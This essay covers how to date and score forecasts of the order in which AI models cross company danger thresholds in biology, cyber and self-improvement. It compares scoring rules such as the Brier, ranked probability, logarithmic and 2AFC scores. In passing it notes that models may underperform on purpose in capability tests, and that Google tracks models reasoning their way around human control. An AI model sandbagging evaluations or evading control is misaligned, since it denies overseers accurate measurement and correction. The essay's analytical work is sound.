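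Companies have reasons to be late in announcing that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, which is expensive. When the company announced that a later model had reached High in self-improvement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited it "for admitting this rather than dodging". But a company that already has the safeguards loses little by announcing early, and doing so makes it look careful.

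### OpenAI's four dates

OpenAI has a fairly clear public record because it reports a level for each major model in each category.

| Date | Model | Designation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical in cyber | Finding that the model meets the threshold |
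| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Finding that the model meets the threshold |

The July 2025 entry comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, and the February one from its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI dates its first High treatment in cyber to February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialist programming model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, describes that model as the first general-purpose one with safeguards for High cyber capability. GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier programming model, fell short of High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*.

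Earlier system cards also help narrow the self-improvement date. None of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reached High in that category. Nor did GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

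The recorded order is therefore High biology, High cyber, Critical cyber, High self-improvement. The gaps are 203, 208 and 77 days.

### Do the other companies' orders agree?

Anthropic also acted on biological risk as a precaution, and did so before OpenAI. On 22 May 2025, 56 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out.

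Anthropic's models had not reached its AI research threshold as of February 2026, so Anthropic and OpenAI agree that biology came before AI research. The two companies can't be compared on cyber in 2025 because Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold.

Google's early warnings came in a different order. Google sets an alert level below each threshold to show that a model may cross the threshold soon. In June 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for cyber but not the threshold. The alert for biology followed in August, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. These dates don't contradict OpenAI's, because a model can reach an alert level without having crossed the threshold. But they make it hard to treat "biology before cyber" as a fact about AI in general, since the order may partly reflect where each company set its levels.

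An order forecast also has to specify whether it covers one company or all of them. High capability in biology arrived on 22 May 2025, going by Anthropic's wording, if the first crossing by any company counts, but on 17 July if only OpenAI counts.

### Persuasion and autonomous replication

The trial version of OpenAI's framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and split autonomy into self-improvement, autonomous replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction). Of those three, OpenAI now tracks only self-improvement.

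OpenAI tracks a category only if it meets five tests. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that the threat models for replication were not mature enough.

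Its description of replication is also narrow, covering only a model that replicates without using an ability from another tracked category. A model that spread by breaking into computers would presumably count towards cyber instead, so replication might never get its own date even if models were replicating.

The other two companies moved in the same direction. Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint for general autonomy in October 2024. Google removed its autonomy threshold in February 2025 and added levels for models that might use reasoning to get around human control. Google moved in the opposite direction on persuasion, adding a threshold for it in September 2025 and reporting two months later that Gemini 3 Pro had not crossed it.

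A capability that has not arrived by the time of scoring is right-censored, meaning the scorer knows only that its date falls later. If a company deletes the threshold, the case is different, because there is no longer anything for a model to cross. OpenAI's removal of its persuasion threshold voided a question in a forecasting survey.

### "Cannot rule out" and "meets"

OpenAI made its two earliest designations without definitive evidence that the models had crossed the relevant thresholds. It applied safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model had reached High in cybersecurity. This is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but the designation date then marks when OpenAI became worried, which may be well before the model could do what the threshold describes.

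Public statements can be more definite than the findings in a system card. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on the day it launched, but the system card contained no such finding.

Critical cyber has two possible arrival dates for the same reason. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached it. The August date is correct by the standard OpenAI had used for ChatGPT agent.

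Applying one standard throughout gives these dates:

| Event | If "cannot rule out" is enough | If OpenAI must find that a model meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High biology | 17 July 2025 | 17 November 2026 at face value, possibly still open |
| High cyber | 5 February 2026 | 1 September 2026 at the latest |
| Critical cyber | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| High self-improvement | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 |

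The stricter standard reverses the order of biology and cyber. Astra's Critical designation shows that it had also passed High in cyber, but on 3 September OpenAI was still applying the High designation in biology as a precaution, and it noted that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The November date for biology is doubtful because OpenAI's wording is loose. In November it wrote that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold for biology, but the summary of the September card also described Astra as "reaching" High, while the detailed section described the designation as a precaution.

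A forecaster who gave biology a 0.8 chance of coming before cyber would get a Brier score of 0.04 under the looser standard and 0.64 under the stricter one.

### High before Critical

Some orders are impossible whatever the evidence shows. Let B stand for High biology, C for High cyber, K for Critical cyber and S for High self-improvement. Four events can normally happen in 24 orders. But a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself has already automated the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Any model at K is therefore also at C. K can't come before C, which removes half the orders and leaves 12:

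- B first: BCKS, BCSK, BSCK
- C first: CBKS, CBSK, CKBS, CKSB, CSBK, CSKB
- S first: SBCK, SCBK, SCKB

One model could cross both cyber thresholds in a single jump, but that would be a tie and not a reversal.

The requirement that High cyber (C) come before Critical cyber (K) changes the reference forecast. If the 12 possible orders are equally likely, C has a one-half chance of coming first, B and S have a quarter each, and K has none. A forecaster who gives C a 50% chance of coming first has therefore shown no insight into AI. Predicting that C will precede K shows none either, though it earns a perfect score on that pair. With High and Critical thresholds in all three fields, the constraint reduces the number of possible orders from 720 to 90.

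The level names are much less useful for comparing capabilities across fields. OpenAI defines High as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical as creating a new route with no ready precedent. But High in biology is already a direct danger to the public, while High in self-improvement is mainly an early sign that AI research may be starting to accelerate. OpenAI wants to have made large investments in safety and security by that point, before self-improvement becomes dangerous at Critical.

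The choice of level can also reverse the order. Biology reached High before cyber did, if precautionary designations count, but cyber reached Critical first. OpenAI has put Astra and its successors at Critical in cyber but only at High in biology. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve Critical in biology, though he is "not so confident that they don't". The reversal holds unless someone concludes that an earlier model crossed a threshold unnoticed.

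### How firm is the evidence behind a date?

OpenAI can't test directly whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, so it uses substitutes. For High biology it has four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold" taken from the performance of human experts. Astra's percentages were these:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
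|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because it trains its models to decline dangerous questions, so a refusal may hide knowledge. Astra passed three of the four tests with this adjustment, but would have failed the tacit-knowledge test without it. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests Astra passed because models may have reached the limit of what those tests can measure.

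The human baselines also come from small samples. The threshold for unpublished protocols is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists' scores, so two or three people's scores largely determine it. The baseline for published protocols included 19 scientists.

The tests for Critical biology are newer and rougher. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, where the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI says it was difficult to set thresholds for its three newest tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

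OpenAI had stronger evidence for Critical cyber capability because it could test the model on real software. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas.

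Deciding whether that meets the written threshold still takes judgement. One route to Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's experts describe two targets. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may differ because the targets and amounts of time were different. A sceptic could reasonably have waited for more evidence, though OpenAI's decision was also reasonable for a cautious company.

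Test errors can make a capability appear to arrive earlier or later than it did. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspects the score is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one from its training data. Errors like this make the arrival date too early, while refusals, weak prompting and models that underperform on purpose make it too late. OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound on what a model can do.

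### What a faulty record does to a score

Suppose a forecaster believes, correctly, that biology has a 0.9 chance of arriving before self-improvement. Suppose also that the record gets the order of such pairs wrong one time in ten. That error rate is an illustration and not an estimate. The chance that the record shows biology first is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

With a perfect record, the honest forecast of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.09. With the faulty record, its expected score rises to 0.154, and its expected skill against a 50% reference forecast falls from 0.64 to 0.38. A forecast of 0.82 would score slightly better, at 0.148. Even a proper scoring rule therefore gives the forecaster a reason to move the forecast towards 50%, because it rewards an honest prediction of what the scorer will record, which may differ from what happens.

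A scorer who knew the error rate could correct for it. If e is the chance that the record is wrong, the corrected score is

[(1 − e) × score for the recorded outcome − e × score for the opposite outcome] ÷ (1 − 2e)

Averaged over many pairs, this correction recovers the scores that a perfect record would have given. A single corrected score can look absurd, however. For example, the forecast of 0.9 gets −0.09 if the record shows biology first. Nobody knows e for AI thresholds, so the formula is more useful for estimating how much errors in the record could change the scores than for correcting them.

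Dating errors harm an order forecast when they differ between capabilities and are large compared with the gaps between dates. If companies announced every crossing three months early, the order would still be right. Suppose each recorded date misses the true one by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 60 days. If the recorded dates are the only evidence, the 203-day gap between High biology and High cyber leaves less than a 1% chance that the true order is the reverse. For the 77-day gap between Critical cyber and High self-improvement, that chance is about 18%.

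The 77-day gap is also uncertain because OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying *externally* at High in self-improvement. An unreleased model could have reached that level earlier. If one did so before September, High self-improvement arrived before Critical cyber, and the public record has the two in the wrong order.

### Writing the rule in advance

Forecasting contests use a resolution rule, a written statement of how the organisers will decide what happened. For an order of capabilities the rule has to settle several things before anyone submits a forecast:

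- Which text counts. Organisers should name the version of the threshold and keep a copy. The critic who wrote *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes, which was incomplete. Constantin reports that OpenAI now thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building.
- Whether a precaution counts as an arrival.
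- Whether unreleased models count, and whether the date is that of the finding, the announcement or the release.
- Which statement wins if a system card and an executive disagree.
- What happens to ties. Under the stricter standard above, High biology and High self-improvement could share a date because OpenAI announced both in one document.
- What happens if the company rewrites or deletes the threshold.
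- When scoring ends.

A usable rule might date each arrival from the first official document in which OpenAI states that one of its models, released or not, meets the threshold as worded on 15 April 2025, or that it cannot rule this out. Posts by executives don't count. If two capabilities arrive on the same date, the tie counts as half an outcome for each order. If OpenAI withdraws a threshold, three outside experts, whom the organisers name beforehand, judge later models against the old text. Any threshold still uncrossed on 31 December 2028 is right-censored.

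Applied to the published record, this rule moves Critical cyber to 7 August 2026, leaves the other three dates unchanged and gives the order BCKS. But it rewards people for predicting how cautious OpenAI will be. Replacing "cannot rule out" with "meets" would reduce this problem, but some arrivals could then stay unresolved for years until laboratory studies are done.

Organisers could instead ask an outside panel to decide every case, which would take the decision away from the companies. The panel would need access to unreleased models and would probably be slower, but its votes could show doubt in the score. If four of five members conclude that biology came first, the scorer can set the outcome y in the Brier formula to 0.8 instead of 1. Forecasters then get their best expected score by reporting the share of the panel they expect to side with biology.

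## Scoring a capability's place in the order

Once the record shows the order in which capabilities appeared, such as biology (B), then cyber (C), then AI self-improvement (S), a scorer can compare it with the forecast. If B appeared first, a forecaster who expected it second was closer than one who expected it last. The ranked probability score (RPS) accounts for how far off a forecast was. Applying it to AI capabilities is an illustration and isn't based on a published study.

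### The ranked probability score, step by step

The meteorologist Edward Epstein published the score in 1969. Allan Murphy showed in the same year that it is strictly proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Murphy wrote about the score again in 1970 and 1971. He had been Epstein's doctoral student, as Wilks recalls in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*.

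The invented forecast in the first section gave B a 0.40 chance of coming first, 0.35 of coming second and 0.25 of coming third. If B arrives first, the calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the forecast probabilities place by place. B has a 0.40 chance of coming first and a 0.75 chance of coming first or second. The total for all three places is always 1, so the scorer can leave it out.
2. Do the same for the outcome. B came first, so the totals are 1 and 1.
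3. Square the gaps: (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 and (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625.
4. Add the squares and divide by the number of places minus one: 0.4225 ÷ 2 = 0.211.

For r places the formula is

RPS = [(X₁ − O₁)² + (X₂ − O₂)² + … + (Xᵣ₋₁ − Oᵣ₋₁)²] ÷ (r − 1)

where X₂, for example, is the forecast probability that the capability takes second place or better, and O₂ is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Some researchers leave out the division, so raw scores from different papers may be on different scales.

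Each squared gap is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question. With three capabilities, the questions are "Will B come first?" and "Will B come first or second?", and the RPS is the average of the two Brier scores. Forecasters get the best expected score on each question by reporting their true beliefs, so doing this also gives them the best expected average. With only two places, there is only one question, so the RPS equals the Brier score, as DTC's *Verification Statistics for Probabilistic Forecasts*, a guide for meteorologists, points out.

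The Brier score also has a version for several categories, which adds up the squared errors across all of them, but it ignores their order. Suppose B came first, and two forecasters had given these probabilities:

| First | Second | Third | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.170 |

The Brier scores are equal because the errors are the same three numbers in a different order. The forecaster who gave B a 0.8 chance of coming first or second gets a better RPS than the one who gave it 0.7.

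### From one capability to the whole order

Sports statisticians have extended the RPS to complete rankings. Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions*, calculate it for every team in a tournament and take the average. They wanted an alternative to judging forecasts only by the winner. For example, one forecast for the 2018 World Cup looked foolish when its favourite, Germany, went out in the first round, even though it had given Germany only a 13.5% chance of winning.

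Their method suits capabilities well. The forecasters submit everything before the tournament starts, it happens once, and their forecast is a grid of teams and places like the one for B, C and S. If the capabilities arrive in the order B, C, S, the invented forecast scores as follows:

| Capability | Actual place | Forecast totals | Outcome totals | RPS | RPS for equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
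| B | First | 0.40, 0.75 | 1, 1 | 0.211 | 0.278 |
| C | Second | 0.40, 0.80 | 0, 1 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| S | Third | 0.20, 0.45 | 0, 0 | 0.121 | 0.278 |
| Mean | | | | 0.144 | 0.222 |

The skill score against equal chances is 1 − 0.144 ÷ 0.222 = 0.35. Most of the improvement comes from S, which the forecaster correctly expected to appear last.

Ekstrøm and colleagues also let the scorer weight the places. A planner who can prepare for only one capability in time might put all the weight on first place, which lowers the skill to 0.16. Putting all the weight on last place raises it to 0.54. The method can also group places. A scorer with five capabilities could use first, second and "third or later" if nobody needs to know the order of the rest.

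The skill of 0.35 comes from a single order, so it could owe much to luck. Even if the invented probabilities are exactly right, the expected skill is only 0.07, and there is a 45% chance that the forecast will do worse than equal chances. Luck matters less when there are more competitors. Ekstrøm and colleagues simulated knockout tournaments between closely matched teams and made forecasts from the teams' true strengths. These ideal forecasts failed to beat equal chances 15% of the time with 8 teams and 4% of the time with 32. Lists of dangerous capabilities usually have fewer than 8 entries, so luck is likely to affect their scores even more.

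They also tried the score on real forecasts of the 2018 World Cup, with the 32 teams grouped into seven ranks. A forecast that gave every team the same chances scored 0.120, and the best forecast, which used a bookmaker's odds, scored 0.086, a skill of 0.28. That forecaster had far more past results to learn from than anyone has for AI.

A ranking published without probabilities scores badly, because the scorer has to treat it as certain. If the invented probabilities are right, BCS is the most likely order, but a forecaster who declares it certain has an expected score of 0.35, much worse than the 0.222 expected from assigning equal chances. Ekstrøm and colleagues found the same in simulations of knockout tournaments between closely matched teams, where a confident ranking by true strength did worse on average than equal chances.

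### Choosing the reference forecast

A forecast that gives each capability an equal chance of every place in the order scores (n + 1) ÷ 6n for n capabilities, whatever order occurs. That is 0.222 for three capabilities and 0.208 for four, and it approaches 0.167 as n grows. Raw scores for lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

Only 12 of the 24 orders of the previous section's four thresholds are possible, because High cyber must come before Critical cyber. A forecaster who knew only this and gave each of the 12 an equal chance would score 0.169 on average if all 12 were in fact equally likely. Compared with the usual 0.208, that is a skill of 0.19, all of it from knowing how the thresholds are defined.

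The 12 possible orders therefore make a fairer reference. But their score varies with the outcome, unlike the usual reference's score, so the skill score may no longer be proper. A scorer can avoid this problem by reporting the reference's score minus the forecast's score.

### The logarithmic score of the whole order

The tournament score uses only the grid of places, so it can't separate forecasters whose grids match but whose pair probabilities differ.

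A scorer who has a probability for every order can use the logarithmic score instead. The invented forecast gave BCS a probability of 0.30, so if that order occurs, the forecast scores −ln 0.30 = 1.20. A forecast that gives each of the six orders an equal chance scores −ln(1/6) = 1.79. The difference between the scores shows that the invented forecast gave the actual order e^(1.79 − 1.20) = 1.8 times as much probability as the equal-chance forecast did.

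The logarithmic score is *local*, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the order that occurred. Suppose two forecasters each gave BCS a 0.30 chance. One split the remaining 0.70 equally between BSC and CBS, each one swap of neighbours away from BCS. The other put all 0.70 on SCB, the complete reversal. If BCS occurs, both have a logarithmic score of 1.20, but their tournament scores are 0.082 and 0.327. The second is much worse than the score for a forecast of equal chances.

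The logarithmic score is also infinite if a forecaster gave the actual order zero probability. Five capabilities can appear in 120 orders, so a forecaster could easily do this by accident, for instance by assigning probabilities to only the 20 most plausible. Organisers who use the score should require a small minimum probability for every order.

### Should a near miss count?

Most of the debate about distance has concerned football, where the outcomes are a home win, a draw and an away win. Constantinou and Fenton (2011), in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, argue that a draw lies between the other two, because visitors who trail by a goal need one goal to draw and two to win. They invented five matches with two rival forecasts each, and decided which forecast should score better. The RPS gave their chosen forecast the better score in all five matches, and none of the scores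 used in earlier football studies did so in all five.

In one match that the home side wins, one forecast gave a home win, draw and away win probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the other gave 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The two forecasts get the same Brier and logarithmic scores, but the first gets a better ranked probability score (RPS), 0.085 against 0.125, where lower is better. In the match that Constantinou and Fenton call the most controversial, a forecast of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 gets a better RPS than one of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35, even though the home side won and the second forecast gave a home win the higher probability. They defend this with the example of a gambler betting that the home side will not lose. The first forecast put the chance of winning that bet at 95%, and the second put it at 65%.

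Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejects the whole approach. Nobody can tell from one result which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. In the controversial match, the ranked probability score (RPS) would be better for the forecast that gave a home win the lower probability, even if a home win were certain. If the gambler cares only whether the home side loses, Wheatcroft would score forecasts of that question separately.

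The capabilities example supports the objection. The two forecasters gave B probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 for first, second and third place, so they disagreed only about where B would come if it didn't come first. B coming first is no evidence for either view, but the RPS still gives one of them a better score.

Wheatcroft then tested how quickly each score identifies the better forecaster. In one experiment, he used the same five matches with slightly different numbers. For each match, he repeatedly drew results from one of the two rival forecasts, chosen at random each time. The perfect forecaster always gave the forecast that had produced the result, and the imperfect forecaster always gave the other. The logarithmic score generally ranked the perfect forecaster first more often than the RPS did. The gap was especially clear in the match where the forecasts differed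 only over the draw and the away win. There the RPS improved much more slowly as the number of results grew.

The other experiment used bookmakers' odds from 39,343 real matches to create pairs of true and false forecasts. When the two forecasts in a pair were very similar, the logarithmic score did best, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When they differed more, the Brier score and the RPS did about equally well, and the logarithmic score still tended to do better than both.

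These results are good evidence for the logarithmic score when there are many events and one forecaster has the true probabilities, but neither condition holds for AI capabilities. Wheatcroft leaves open which kinds of imperfect forecast a score should favour. He also warns against reading much into his results for very small numbers of matches, where the RPS sometimes did relatively well, and adds that a score for so few events might need a different design.

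People who want distance to count have replied with their own examples. Ekstrøm and colleagues imagine a forecast for four teams. It gives teams 1 and 2 a 0.75 chance of finishing first and second, in that order, and a 0.25 chance of swapping places. It gives teams 3 and 4 the same chances for third and fourth. Both pairs then finish in the reverse order. Under the logarithmic score, applied to each team's place, the forecast does no better than one giving every team an equal chance of each place, although it correctly separated the top two from the bottom two. Under the tournament score, where lower is better, it does slightly better, with 0.188 against 0.208 for equal chances.

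But much of that problem comes from scoring each team separately. If the two pairs are independent, the forecast gave the actual order a chance of 0.25 × 0.25, or one in 16, while treating all orders as equally likely gave it one in 24. The forecast therefore also has the better (lower) logarithmic score for the whole order, 2.77 against 3.18.

A different criticism of the RPS concerns middle places. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that the score implicitly favors symmetric forecasts. If C comes second, for example, a forecast of 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 gets a penalty of 0.1225 and one of 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 gets 0.185, although both gave second place the same chance. Constantinou and Fenton consider this a virtue, because the first forecast favors neither first nor third place. The review describes an alternative that adds up the gaps before squaring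 them, but this is worse because it is not proper. A forecaster who believes 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 can cut the expected penalty by 14% by declaring second place certain.

Researchers still disagree about whether a forecast should score worse for putting probability on outcomes further from the one that occurred. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses the ranked probability score (RPS) for a model's confidence levels because the Brier and logarithmic scores treat all mistakes as equally wrong, however far off they are. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) reports both the RPS and the logarithmic score because of Wheatcroft's criticism of the RPS.

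The choice of score should depend on its purpose. The logarithmic score of the whole order is better for finding out whose probabilities deserve trust, provided that forecasters can supply all the probabilities. A planner has a reason to count how far a forecast was from the actual place, because if biology comes first, a government that expected it second will probably have its defences closer to ready than one that expected it last. The tournament score counts this distance and needs only the grid, which for five capabilities means 25 numbers instead of 120.

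*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) constructs proper scores for categories with any pattern of links between them. The six orders of B, C and S form such a pattern if we link every two orders that differ by one swap of neighbours. A score of this kind could eventually use the probability of every order and still treat BSC as closer to BCS than SCB is.

### Forecasts that name one level

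Many public predictions contain no probabilities. For example, "High by the end of 2027" names one of three levels a capability might have reached by then (below High, High or Critical). Meteorologists have the same problem with tiered warnings, such as strong wind, gale and storm warnings.

The simplest score is the share of correct forecasts, but forecasters can do well on it by always naming the most common level. If 2 out of 100 new models cross a threshold, a forecaster who always says "no" is right 98% of the time. To avoid this problem, meteorologists developed *equitable* scores, which give the same expected score to every constant forecast and to random guessing. The Gerrity score is probably the most popular equitable score for forecasts with several categories. It gives more credit for correctly forecasting rare categories and larger penalties for larger errors. DTC's *Multicategorical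 Skill Scores* recommends it for measuring how much better than chance forecasts identify the right category.

Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, object that scores like the Gerrity score can encourage people to overstate rare events. With two categories, the Gerrity score is the share of events that the forecaster predicted minus the share of non-events that the forecaster wrongly predicted as events. If 2 of 100 models cross a threshold, an extra "yes" adds 1/2 to the score when the model crosses and subtracts only 1/98 when it doesn't. Saying "yes" therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of a crossing is above 2%, the overall rate.

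Suppose 2 of 100 models cross the threshold. A forecaster warns about 20 models that each have a 5% chance of crossing, and catches one of the two. The score is the share of crossings caught minus the share of non-crossing models that drew a warning, or 1/2 − 19/98 = 0.31, even though 19 of the 20 warnings were false alarms. A forecaster who warns only when a crossing is more likely than not would give no warnings here and score 0.

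Warning at a low probability can be sensible. *Forecast verification* gives the example of fog at airports, where missing an event is so serious that deliberate overforecasting may be justified. With the Gerrity score, however, the cut-off for warning depends on how often the event occurs instead of how serious a mistake would be. The cut-off also moves as events accumulate, and with three categories the rule for choosing a category becomes hard to explain. For AI capabilities, there is hardly any data on past frequency from which to calculate the cut-off.

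Taggart and colleagues, from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, propose a fixed risk framework instead. Its designer chooses the boundaries between levels, a weight for each boundary, and a number α between 0 and 1 that sets the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. A forecast that is too low pays α times the weight of every boundary it missed, and one that is too high pays 1 − α times the weight of every boundary it wrongly crossed. In an example about heavy rain they set α at 0.75, the lower boundary's weight at 1 and the upper one's at 4. With the same values for capability levels, the penalties are these:

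| Forecast | Actually below High | Actually High | Actually Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| High | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Critical | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

A forecaster's best strategy is to name the highest level that has more than a 1 − α chance (here 25%) of being reached or exceeded. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 50% chance to below High, 30% to High and 20% to Critical. The chance of High or above is 50% and the chance of Critical is only 20%, so the forecaster should name High. That forecast has the lowest expected penalty, 0.725, compared with 0.975 for below High and 0.925 for Critical.

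A 25% cut-off suits safeguards that cost a quarter of the loss they would prevent, because such safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of that loss is above 25%. The designer can therefore derive α from the cost of the safeguards and the size of the loss, and announce the cut-off before anyone makes a forecast.

Taggart and colleagues used these penalties to compare an automated rainfall forecast with the official one, which meteorologists edit by hand, at 110 places in New South Wales over two years. The total scores were too close to separate, but the errors were very different. The official forecast predicted the top category 219 times and caught 65 of the 114 cases of very heavy rain, while the automated one predicted it 48 times and caught 27. Misses made up 87% of the automated forecast's penalty, compared with 49% of the official one's.

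The framework can also reduce the penalty for near misses. Suppose someone predicted "High by the end of 2027" and a model crossed the threshold on 31 March 2028. If the designer discounts errors of less than a year, the penalty is about a quarter of the full amount. This would be useful for scoring capability forecasts, because a company's caution can move the recorded date by weeks or months.

Fixed risk scores work best when forecasters know the cut-off in advance. Someone who said "High by 2027" in 2024 may have meant that it was more likely than not, or only that the risk was worth preparing for, and the two meanings call for different values of α. Naming a level also hides how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Under a 25% cut-off, a forecaster who gives Critical a 26% chance and one who gives it 99% would both say "Critical".

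## Scoring which of two capabilities came first

To choose which defence to build first, the government in the worked decision needed the probability that biology arrives before cyber. The tournament score doesn't test that probability directly, because it scores each capability on its own place in the order. The 2AFC score and the Brier score of pair probabilities are both calculated from pairs of capabilities.

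### The two-alternative forced choice test

Weather forecasters often have to tell officials and the public how often they are right. In 2009 Mason and Weigel, in *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes*, proposed answering with the two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test. Take two cases with different outcomes, such as a day with a tornado and a day without one. Look only at the forecasts for the two days and say which was the tornado day. Then repeat this for every such pair and report the share of correct answers. If the forecasts for the two days are identical, they give no reason to choose either day, and the pair earns half a mark:

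2AFC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs with different outcomes

Perfect forecasts score 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

The test corrects a famous mistake. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the totals:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
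|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

The 2AFC test pairs each of the 51 tornado cases with each of the 2,752 others, which makes 140,352 pairs. Finley's forecasts put 28 × 2,680 = 75,040 of them in the right order and 23 × 72 = 1,656 in the wrong order. The other 63,656 are ties, each counting as half. The score is (75,040 + 31,828) ÷ 140,352, or about 76%. If a forecaster never predicts a tornado, every pair is a tie and the score is 50%, the same as for guessing.

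The philosopher Charles Peirce devised a similar score in 1884. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of cases without a tornado in which Finley had forecast one, which gave 0.523. The 2AFC score for yes-or-no forecasts is (1 + Peirce's score) / 2. Peirce's score is also the Gerrity score for two categories, so the 2AFC score, like the Gerrity score, can encourage yes-or-no forecasters to overstate rare events.

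Scores also depend on how fine a distinction the forecaster has to make. Mason and Weigel applied the test to 40 years of forecasts of a Pacific temperature index that tracks El Niño. The forecasts scored almost 99% at separating warm years from the rest, but only 87% at ranking all 40 years. A score for ranking capabilities therefore cannot be compared with a score for predicting which of them will arrive by a given deadline.

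### From tornadoes to capabilities

The test applies to capabilities if each capability is treated as a case and its arrival date as the outcome. This application is an illustration, though Mason and Weigel mention a similar use in weather, ranking the dates when monsoons begin.

Suppose biology (B), cyber (C) and AI self-improvement (S) arrive in that order. The invented forecast from the first section then gets these marks:

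| Pair | Forecast probability | 2AFC mark | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B before C | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.2500 |
| B before S | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 |
| C before S | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| Mean | | 0.83 | 0.154 |

The forecast has two correct pairs and one tie, so its 2AFC score is 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83.

Statisticians more often report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect ranking. To see how the two are related, call the shares of right, wrong and tied pairs r, w and t. The 2AFC score is r + t/2. Doubling it and subtracting one gives 2r + t − 1, which equals r − w because the three shares add up to 1. Here tau is 2 × 0.83 − 1 = 0.67. (Statisticians have other versions of tau that treat ties differently.)

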